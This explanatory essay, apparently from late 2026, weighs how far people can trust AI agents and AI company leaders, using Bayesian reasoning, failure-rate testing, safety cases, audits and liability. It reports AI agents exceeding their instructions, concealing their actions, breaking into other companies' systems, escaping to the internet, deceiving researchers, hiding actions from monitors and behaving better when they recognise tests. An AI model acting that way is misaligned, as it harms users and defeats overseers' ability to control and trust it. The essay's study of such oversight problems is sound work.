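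An agent may also serve someone other than its user. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, told CBS that shoppers who use Walmart's agent, Sparky, have baskets almost 40% larger than those of other shoppers. People planning a big shop may be more inclined to use Sparky, so the figure doesn't prove that using it leads people to buy more. But Walmart built Sparky and profits from larger baskets, and customers can't tell from a suggestion whether it is meant to benefit them.

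### What experts would let an agent do

Most of the experts journalists have interviewed would let an agent look for things but not pay for them. Lynette Owens of TrendLife, which advises households about AI, is happy for agents to compare deals but wouldn't give one her credit card. Hed Kovetz, a security expert, would love the help but keeps agents away from his email, bank details and health records. Rishi Bhargava, a co-founder of the security company Descope, worries most about email, because anyone who controls an inbox can use it to reset the passwords of other accounts.

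This advice is more convincing from someone who sells agents than from security companies, which profit from such worries. Andrew Lee founded Tasklet, whose agent committed Heyneman to the $30,000 fee. He told CBS that agents are fully capable of shopping but "fundamentally hard to trust", and that his company doesn't recommend using them for it.

Matt Fredrikson, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives his agents a fair amount of autonomy but monitors them with tools his own company makes. He advises other people to ask an agent for a plain summary of how it did a task. This will catch honest misunderstandings, but it is weak protection against an agent that conceals what it did, as Sol sometimes did, so the user should compare the summary with a bank statement or sent emails. T.J. Marlin, who heads Guardrail Technologies, wants stricter conditions for any AI that handles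 money, according to Scripps News' *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks*. These include clear limits, a way to stop the AI and a record of what it did, which is close to what Satya Nadella recommends to companies.

The experts disagree more about what an agent's mistake would cost than about how well agents work, and the cost to a customer depends partly on whether her card issuer covers it. Douglas Wood, a media and technology lawyer, says that a customer who gives an agent her card has authorised it to spend. If it exceeds her instructions, he argues, federal law doesn't protect her and she can't sue the agent. American Express, however, has promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by certain agents' errors.

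A customer who doesn't know which rule applies to her can still limit the loss. She could give the agent a prepaid card with $50 on it and its own email address, and forward it only the messages it needs. The agent would be less useful than one that can see her whole inbox, and she would have to forward messages herself. But if it misunderstood her or followed a criminal's instructions, she would lose at most $50 and the privacy of the few messages she had forwarded.

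## Whether technology leaders' statements are evidence

A customer deciding how much to entrust to an AI agent can't run it 122 times first, as the UK's AI Security Institute did. She is more likely to have heard Dario Amodei call for a slowdown, or Jensen Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. Both men know far more about AI than she does, and both make money from it. Their statements are evidence only if they would have said something else had the facts been different.

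### Why leaders warn

Leaders of AI companies know things that outsiders don't. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Few people outside the company could have known how many organisations had been told.

A warning also seems to work against the person giving it. Buyers tend to believe a car dealer who tells them that the gearbox is worn, because he would rather sell the car. But an AI executive may gain from a warning in ways that the dealer does not:

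- It can advertise the product. To say that AI could take over the internet is also to say that AI is extremely powerful, which may attract investors.
- It can shape regulation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).
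- It can move liability. A company that has told users to check every answer can blame them when they don't.
- It can hinder rivals, since an industry-wide slowdown helps any company that has fallen behind. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's models went through a rough patch compared with OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, which is when Amodei called for one.

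Leaders who reassure the public also have financial motives. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down, and Microsoft would sell some of the controls that Satya Nadella recommends.

A leader with a motive to make a statement is more likely to make it whether or not it is true, so a listener learns less from hearing it. Amodei's timing in September was convenient, but that matters less because he had been giving similar warnings for years.

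### How far a warning should change someone's mind

A listener can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, to calculate how much a leader's warning should change her mind. Suppose 100 companies have unsafe AI systems and 100 have safe ones, and that leaders would warn of danger 80% of the time when their systems are unsafe and 60% of the time when they are safe. She would hear 140 warnings, 80 of them about unsafe systems. Hearing one should therefore raise her belief that a system is unsafe only from 50% to 80/140, or about 57%.

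Now suppose a company does something expensive, such as giving up a profitable release, and that companies would do this 40% of the time when their systems are unsafe and 5% of the time when they are safe. Out of 100 companies with unsafe systems and 100 with safe ones, 45 would act, and 40 of those would have unsafe systems. Her belief that this company's system is unsafe should rise to 40/45, or 89%.

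| What she observes | How often, if unsafe | How often, if safe | Her belief that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| No warning | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| A costly action | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| No costly action | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| An action that turns out to be cheap | 40% | 30% | 57% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two middle columns. The costly action is less common than the warning, but a company with an unsafe system is eight times as likely to take it as a company with a safe one. In the last row, companies with safe systems act nearly as often as the others, perhaps because a pause is good publicity, so the action is no stronger evidence than a warning.

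Her starting estimate also matters. If she had put the chance of danger at 10%, the warning would raise it only to 13% and the costly action to 47%. Warnings from more leaders are stronger evidence if the leaders reach their views separately. Three independent warnings would raise her estimate from 50% to 70%, but three leaders who repeat one another would leave it near 57%.

A costly pause is therefore bad news about a company's systems, even when it reflects well on the company.

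### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said it did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring.

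The pause adds little to the evidence from the attack, because a company whose agents had just broken into another company would probably stop to repair its test environment even if it thought the models were fine. But OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. It wouldn't need that evidence if an insecure test environment were the only problem, so it was apparently worried about the models too. This counts against Yann LeCun's view that poorly designed tests explain the incident.

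OpenAI wrote of "great cost" but gave no total. Work on products for customers continued, and experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is very little for a company that was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by November. The new monitoring may prove more expensive because it is ongoing and, by OpenAI's estimate, uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

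In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it says it fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found several other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organizations had not verified this.

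OpenAI also canceled a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a *New York Times* report that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

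OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative than the training pauses, because no customer had yet seen the model misbehave and OpenAI could have released it. However, an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too, much as Mark Zuckerberg's argument about competition predicts. The decision is good evidence that the model was unreliable, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a profitable model to protect people who are not its customers.

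OpenAI's other releases make the sacrifice look smaller. It launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra with a new Sol on 17 November, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. OpenAI rates both November models "Critical" for hacking ability, and GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The company extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, but it decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

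### Anthropic's changed pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

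The pledge was easy to keep while Anthropic could meet its own conditions, and the company withdrew it as competition made it harder to keep. The withdrawal doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere when it made the pledge, and changing it openly was better than quietly breaking it. But listeners should give little weight to any promise that a company can cancel by itself.

In the same month, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, a condition that would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Donald Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case, according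 to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose business over how people use its models, but much weaker evidence about whether the models do what their users ask.

Anthropic has also held back some training. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, 9to5Mac reported, and Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's call for pacing. Fable 5.2 was out by mid-November. Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models, but Anthropic's releases that autumn gave little sign that its chief executive wanted the industry to slow down.

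Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October, and thezvi read the filing as indicating that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone. Five weeks later Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay without waiting for anyone else, which was more than it had told investors to expect.

### Warnings written for investors

That filing contains some of the most extreme warnings any company has given investors, including that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The section is 93 pages long, compared with 38 for SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

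The length of a company's list of risks is poor evidence that its systems are dangerous. Companies must disclose risks before they sell shares, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. A company may be sued if it leaves out a risk that later materialises, but it faces almost no penalty for listing one that never does. A company with safe systems would therefore include such warnings nearly as often as one with dangerous systems.

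Some details are more useful as evidence. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. It also said that Claude performs a growing share of the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. A company could look powerful without disclosing anything so specific, and misleading investors about it could be expensive.

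The filing also gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic talks about doom to impress investors. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down in the filing, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. If Anthropic were using doom to attract investors, it would probably emphasize the danger in a prospectus.

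But Anthropic also says in its IPO filing that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to slow with waiting periods. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A listener can believe Anthropic's warnings and still doubt that it will act on them when doing so threatens the business.

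### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems.
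3. An outside auditor that assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The Accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories include Nvidia and Meta, whose leaders think the alarm is overdone, and Anthropic, whose leader thinks it is justified. Because companies with such different views all signed, a signature is very weak evidence of which of them is right or how safe their systems are.

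The accord may become more informative as its deadlines pass, because outsiders will be able to see which companies miss them. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by that January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But hiring an auditor demands little of a company, and its response when an auditor finds a fault in a model that is about to go on sale will be a better test.

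Lawyers at Baker Botts expect the Federal Trade Commission to compel executives to testify and hand over documents in its investigation of several AI companies. The commission may learn more this way than from what executives post on X, because leaving out embarrassing information is harder and riskier under a legal demand for records.

### How far the public believes these leaders

Most Americans discount what technology leaders tell them, or at least doubt their intentions. Between 16 and 23 November, the Pew Research Center asked 1,754 adults how much confidence they had that various groups would act in the public's best interest. Only 4% had a great deal of confidence in technology company leaders and 29% had a fair amount, while 45% had little and 22% had none, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026). The margin of error was 2.6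 percentage points.

In Pew Research Center's full results, the 33% total is effectively tied with the 32% for elected officials, although Pew describes it as lower than the totals for the other groups it asked about. Business leaders scored 38%, journalists 52% and the military about 75%.

This distrust is older than the current warnings. Three years before ChatGPT appeared, 77% of Americans thought technology leaders acted unethically at least some of the time, and 55% thought they rarely or never admitted mistakes (Pew Research Center's *Why Americans Don’t Fully Trust Many Who Hold Positions of Power* (2019)). Amodei says the causes go back decades and no publicity campaign would change people's minds. He thinks one of the few things that might is "actually curing cancer" (Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026)).

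Polls about individual leaders don't show whether the public rewards caution. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports that in a survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 for CNBC, 76% distrusted Amodei to act responsibly on AI, compared with about 70% for Zuckerberg, Huang and Sam Altman, and 65% for Nadella. But Amodei did better than Altman and Zuckerberg in a May survey of 1,566 registered voters. His negative ratings exceeded his positive ones by 33 points, compared with 51 for Altman and 66 for Zuckerberg (Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026)). The two polls surveyed different groups and asked different questions, and many respondents may have known little about some of the men they rated.

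The polls' wording matters too. Pew asked about something close to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. On 13 November, YouGov asked about the leaders "of major AI companies" in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), which left people to decide whether trustworthy means honest, competent or well-meaning. None of these polls measured whether people believe a particular warning. Someone might think Amodei cares mostly about Anthropic and still believe his warning that AI is dangerous.

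### Whether to distrust the systems too

A listener who distrusts a leader has good reason to ignore his assurances, but she should then go back to what she believed before he spoke. If Zuckerberg would call Meta's agent safe whether or not it was, his saying so should neither raise nor lower her 50% estimate that it is safe. If the piano teacher's agent has handled 1,200 emails correctly, that record is also equally good evidence whatever she thinks of the man who runs the company.

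Her opinion of the company matters when the company could profit at her expense. If she doubts the company's purposes, she has reason to be wary of what the agent recommends she buy or what it does with her pupils' addresses. Her opinion also matters when she has to take the company's word, for example that it has fixed a fault or won't change the model without telling her. She might reasonably let the agent reschedule lessons but not choose where she buys sheet music.

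Trust in a leader doesn't justify trust in the company's AI systems. Amodei may be sincere about the risks of AI, but his sincerity doesn't make Claude less likely to send the wrong email.

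## What evidence would justify trusting an automated decision

A customer can't judge from Amodei's sincerity whether Claude will send the wrong email, so she needs evidence about the agent itself. How much she needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a freight company that files customs declarations for importers could have an AI agent complete and submit each one, which would save $5 of a clerk's time. Most of the agent's mistakes would be harmless, but a serious one, such as putting a shipment of batteries under the wrong tariff code, would cost the company $20,000 in duty, fines and storage.

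### How often an agent may fail

If *p* is the chance of a serious mistake, handing a declaration to an agent saves the company $5 and loses it $20,000 × *p* on average. This saves money overall only if *p* is below 5/20,000, or 1 in 4,000. In general, the chance of failure has to be below the benefit of delegating divided by the loss from a failure. An agent that avoids serious mistakes 99.9% of the time is not reliable enough, because over 4,000 declarations it would save $20,000 and lose an average of $80,000.

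Clerks make mistakes too, so the company should count only the mistakes an agent would add. If a clerk makes a serious mistake once in 5,000 declarations, the agent can fail at a rate of up to 1/5,000 + 1/4,000, or about once in 2,200. If a simple, separate program catches nine in ten of the agent's serious mistakes before submission, the agent can make ten times as many. Controls like Satya Nadella's therefore reduce both the harm an agent does and the amount of evidence its user needs.

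The rule is based on averages, so it suits a company that can absorb a $20,000 loss. If that loss would bankrupt a company, the company should require a lower failure rate or not delegate at all.

### The rule of three

To find out whether the agent is below the limit, the company could let it complete real declarations while a clerk checks each one before submission. If serious mistakes occur independently at a rate *p*, the chance of completing *n* declarations without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* declarations without a serious mistake. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

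To show that the failure rate is below a limit of 1 in 4,000, the company needs about 12,000 trials without a failure. A hundred declarations without a failure rule out only rates above 3%, which is 120 times the limit, though many people would be satisfied with that result.

The 95% is the chance that the test catches an agent that averages one serious mistake per 4,000 declarations, not the probability that an agent that passes is good enough. Such an agent has a 5% chance of getting through 12,000 declarations without a serious mistake, so if a company tested 100 of them, about five would pass by luck.

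Good agents often fail this test. An agent that fails once in 10,000 declarations fails two and a half times less often than the limit allows, but it has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 12,000. A company that insists on a clean record would probably reject it. A fairer test would be longer and would tolerate some failures. If the agent had to complete about 68,000 declarations with no more than ten serious mistakes, an agent at the limit would still have only a 5% chance of passing, while the better agent would have a chance of just over 90%.

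Few companies could run either test alone. At 40 declarations a day and 250 working days a year, a company would need more than 14 months to reach 12,000 declarations and nearly seven years to reach 68,000. A hundred similar companies that pooled their records would reach those totals in three and 17 working days.

Williams proposes something similar for lawyers, with shared tests and software that lets each office run a standard evaluation on its own confidential documents and get comparable results. New York's guidance currently calls for courts and legal aid offices to run their own experiments, so each one measures something slightly different and few others see the results.

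Measuring failures also requires agreement on what counts as one. A tariff code is right or wrong, but two good lawyers may disagree about whether a legal argument is weak. Williams says that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, because each is a particular piece of writing and not a sample. Taken literally, this would rule out his own demand for failure rates by task. His claim is more convincing as a warning that rates make sense only for mistakes people can count, such as invented citations.

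### Trials that repeat one another or differ from the job

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent. If the company ran the agent 120 times on each of 100 old declarations, it would have 12,000 results but little more evidence than 100 declarations can provide. Agents' failures tend to cluster, as METR's tests of GPT-5 and the UK AI Security Institute's July test showed.

Clustering also makes failures more expensive once the agent is in use. If the agent misreads a new battery rule, it may get every battery shipment wrong until somebody notices, and the company could lose $20,000 several times in a day.

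A failure rate measured on ordinary invoices doesn't predict how often the agent will fail when someone is trying to fool it. The rate describes how often the agent meets a case it can't handle, but a smuggler looks for such cases on purpose and can reuse any he finds. The company needs separate tests in which skilled people try to fool the agent, and even those reveal only the weaknesses that the testers thought to look for.

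The test tasks must also resemble the real ones. OpenAI's agents did much worse on the company's own research than one would expect from METR's time horizons. Williams makes the same point about legal benchmarks, which a lawyer can apply to her case only if they include the same kind of task, at a similar length, with the same kind of document. Results on clean text don't carry over to a scanned record of 500 pages. He cites studies in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Those figures are a good reason to check such a tool, but a lawyer can't use them to predict how often it will fail on her brief. The freight company can test its agent more easily because it can use its own invoices, including smudged ones.

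### A record that goes out of date

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks of launching GPT-6 Astra in September. A company that had begun a 14-month test of GPT-6 Astra at launch could either keep testing the old model, if OpenAI still offered it, or start again with the new one. As Williams warns, performance can also change while the version name stays the same.

The agent can also become less reliable while the model stays the same. In Williams's example, an unchanged tool may give outdated answers after legislators amend a statute or a higher court overrules a case. Similarly, a customs agent would become less reliable as soon as a new tariff schedule took effect.

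The old record still has some value after such a change, and the company can recheck the agent much as the piano teacher would after an update. But it can't add the new model's clean trials to the old model's and claim a total of 12,000.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models can distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked which were tests. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while the human comparison group scored 0.92.

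A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports on work by OpenAI and Apollo Research to train models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from their users. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, they found that it made the models behave better. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

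These models are now old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. METR had a similar worry about the successors of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Then only 1,200 of 12,000 failure-free trials are evidence of how it behaves at work, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 400. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence of what it will do when it thinks nobody is testing it.

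This is a smaller problem for the freight company than it sounds. An agent that can't read a smudged invoice can't read it in a test either, so recognizing a test distorts evidence about honest mistakes much less than evidence about deception. The company is also testing on real declarations, which contain few clues that the agent is being tested, although it might work out that a clerk reviews them. Somebody who wants to know whether a powerful agent would break into another company's computers can't test it on real targets, because a break-in during the test would be a real crime.

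### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

Checking would take much less work if an agent could flag its own doubtful work. Suppose the agent assigns a confidence level to each of 1,000 declarations, 99% for 800 of them and 80% for the other 200. These levels are calibrated if they match its actual accuracy, meaning that about 8 of the 800 and 40 of the 200 are wrong. A clerk who checks only the 200 doubtful declarations would then find about 40 of the 48 mistakes.

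An agent that reported 95.2% confidence in all 1,000 would also be calibrated if 48 were wrong, but the clerk wouldn't know which ones to check. This is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, applied here to the agent's confidence in itself. An overconfident agent that reported 99% for all of them and still got 48 wrong would be worse, because a clerk who trusted its figures might check nothing.

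Even the calibrated agent isn't ready to file anything alone. If its 8 mistakes in the confident group are all serious, they cost $160,000, while the company saves $4,000 on those 800 declarations. To file alone, the agent would need a confidence of 99.975%. By the rule of three, the company would again need about 12,000 cases with that stated confidence to confirm it was justified, whereas 200 cases are enough to check a claim of 80% to within about six percentage points. Stated confidence can still help the company decide what to check first.

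Models have often been badly overconfident on hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) tested leading models on very difficult academic questions and had them state their confidence. The models got few right, and their confidence was typically more than 70 percentage points too high. The researchers kept only questions that earlier models had failed, which makes any model look more overconfident than it would on everyday work, and newer models answer far more of them correctly. Still, the result suggests that a model's stated confidence may be unreliable in unusual cases, where a clerk would most want the agent to report low confidence.

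People also misread how confident an AI tool sounds. One witness in the New York hearings that Williams studied complained that AI tools are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable than they are. Steyvers and colleagues found that a longer explanation is enough to raise a reader's confidence. A company should therefore ignore how sure an agent sounds and keep a log comparing its stated confidence with what happened.

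### What a safety case can establish

No company can run 12,000 trials of everything, and nobody wants to cause a disaster to test a system. Engineers in dangerous industries deal with this by writing safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The engineers state a claim, divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each, so that a critic can see which one to challenge.

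Dividing the claim can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the freight company wants to show that fewer than one declaration in 8,000 goes out with a serious mistake. Testing this directly would take 24,000 clean trials. The company could instead argue that the agent makes such a mistake in at most one declaration in 20, that a program comparing tariff codes misses at most one in 20 of those mistakes, and that a second model misses at most one in 20 of the mistakes the program missed. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 8,000. By the rule of three, 60 clean trials would support each claim, so the company would need to test the agent on 60 declarations and each check on 60 planted mistakes.

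The whole safety case now depends on the two checks failing independently. If both read the same bad scan and miss the same mistakes, one declaration in 400 goes out wrong, which is ten times the limit. Writing this assumption down doesn't remove the uncertainty, but it lets somebody test the assumption by planting mistakes that would fool both checks.

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sketch similar arguments for advanced AI. One is that a model is too weak to cause a disaster, and another is that controls would stop it even if it tried. As models become stronger, companies can rely less on weakness and need evidence that the controls work, such as tests in which a red team plays the part of a hostile model. Even then, the real model may find an attack that the red team missed.

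A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service was safe. An AI company that writes its own safety case a week before a launch will also be tempted to assume that its system is safe.

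### What an audit can establish

An outside auditor can check whether the evidence in a safety case is real, but only if the audit's scope includes that check. Many audits have a narrower scope.

Illinois requires developers of frontier models to follow their own safety frameworks, and a third party reports each year on whether they comply, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). These audits are useful for catching a developer that skips a test it promised to run. But the auditor can't say whether the developer promised the right tests, so a company can get a good report by following a weak framework. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by also requiring outsiders to test the models three times a year. Anthropic supports the bill, and OpenAI supports a narrower one.

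On 9 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on independent AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises them. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may audit the controls that AI developers need to comply with California law. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They must state the limits of each audit and keep their records for at least ten years. A second, voluntary tier gives a state credential to "independent verification organizations" that show they know how to assess AI risks.

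These laws do not require developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 instead offers an incentive, since a company sued over harm from its model can cite an audit, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California creating its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. Separate standards would be a nuisance for companies, but requiring auditors to disclose conflicts of interest is an improvement under any standard.

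As of early December 2026, the register does not exist. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order requiring the state to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked for advice by 16 November on whether the law should require on-site auditors at frontier companies, outside checks of their safety filings, and an independently tested "kill switch". Requiring on-site auditors would turn the voluntary promises about embedded evaluators into a legal duty.

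CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor of AB 1405, as saying that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". The comparison slightly overstates what auditing can do, because a teacher knows the right answers. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Auditors face this difficulty as well as developers.

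Auditors can also confirm that a control exists without finding out whether it works. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case Williams discusses, a law firm had a written policy requiring its lawyers to verify an AI tool's output, but one of them still filed documents containing invented material. An auditor who only asked to see the policy would have missed the problem. Similarly, when the technical division of New York's courts approves an AI tool, it is confirming that the tool is safe to run on the courts' computers, and a judge shouldn't take the approval as proof that the tool is good at legal research.

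The freight company should therefore ask what an auditor examined. A report that the supplier followed its own security policy is useful, but it is not evidence that the tariff codes are correct. The company needs an auditor to confirm the supplier's published failure rate for customs work, and no law yet requires such a check.

### What incident reports can establish

An incident report can prove that a type of failure happens. If a supplier claims that its agent never submits a declaration without permission, one well-documented case refutes the claim, however many trials the supplier has run without a failure. If the report explains the cause, other users can also learn what to test. But readers can't calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many tasks the agent performed.

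California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents and protects employees who report serious risks. Newsom's order raises the question of whether the definition of these incidents should cover more cases of lost control. The federal FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to expand the reporting duties and may go ahead without its Republican co-author. None of these rules would require a report about a wrong tariff code, so the freight company's industry would have to collect its own reports of such errors.

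Developers can report only the incidents they detect. In May, an attack using hundreds of packages forced the RubyGems software registry to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). If the researchers are right, RubyGems knew about the attack long before OpenAI, which would have had to report it.

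METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. The safeguard data would help readers interpret the incident reports, because a company that reports no incidents may have safe agents or poor monitoring. Outsiders can tell which only if they know how many planted incidents its monitors catch.

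### What liability can establish

Liability determines who pays after a failure but does not directly measure how often failures occur. It can provide indirect evidence, because companies behave differently when their own money is at stake.

Suppose the supplier of the customs agent offers to cover every $20,000 loss for a fee of $3 per declaration. If the agent fails once in 10,000 times, the guarantee costs the supplier an average of $2 per declaration, leaving a profit of $1, but at one failure in 1,000 it costs $20, a loss of $17. A supplier that knows its agent's record and still sells the guarantee shows that it believes the lower failure rate. The company keeps $2 of its $5 saving per declaration and no longer needs to run 12,000 trials of its own, as long as the supplier can afford to pay for the losses.

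Suppliers tend to make customers responsible for the AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for them. A supplier's willingness to accept responsibility would be a useful sign that its AI is good, and such terms deprive customers of that sign. They don't prove that the AI is bad, because a cautious lawyer would write them for a good product too.

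No federal statute specifically covers liability for AI agents, but existing law covers a good deal of it. The law generally treats an agent as a tool of whoever uses it, and a contract the agent accepts can bind its user even if no person read it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The freight company likewise couldn't avoid responsibility to customs by blaming its software.

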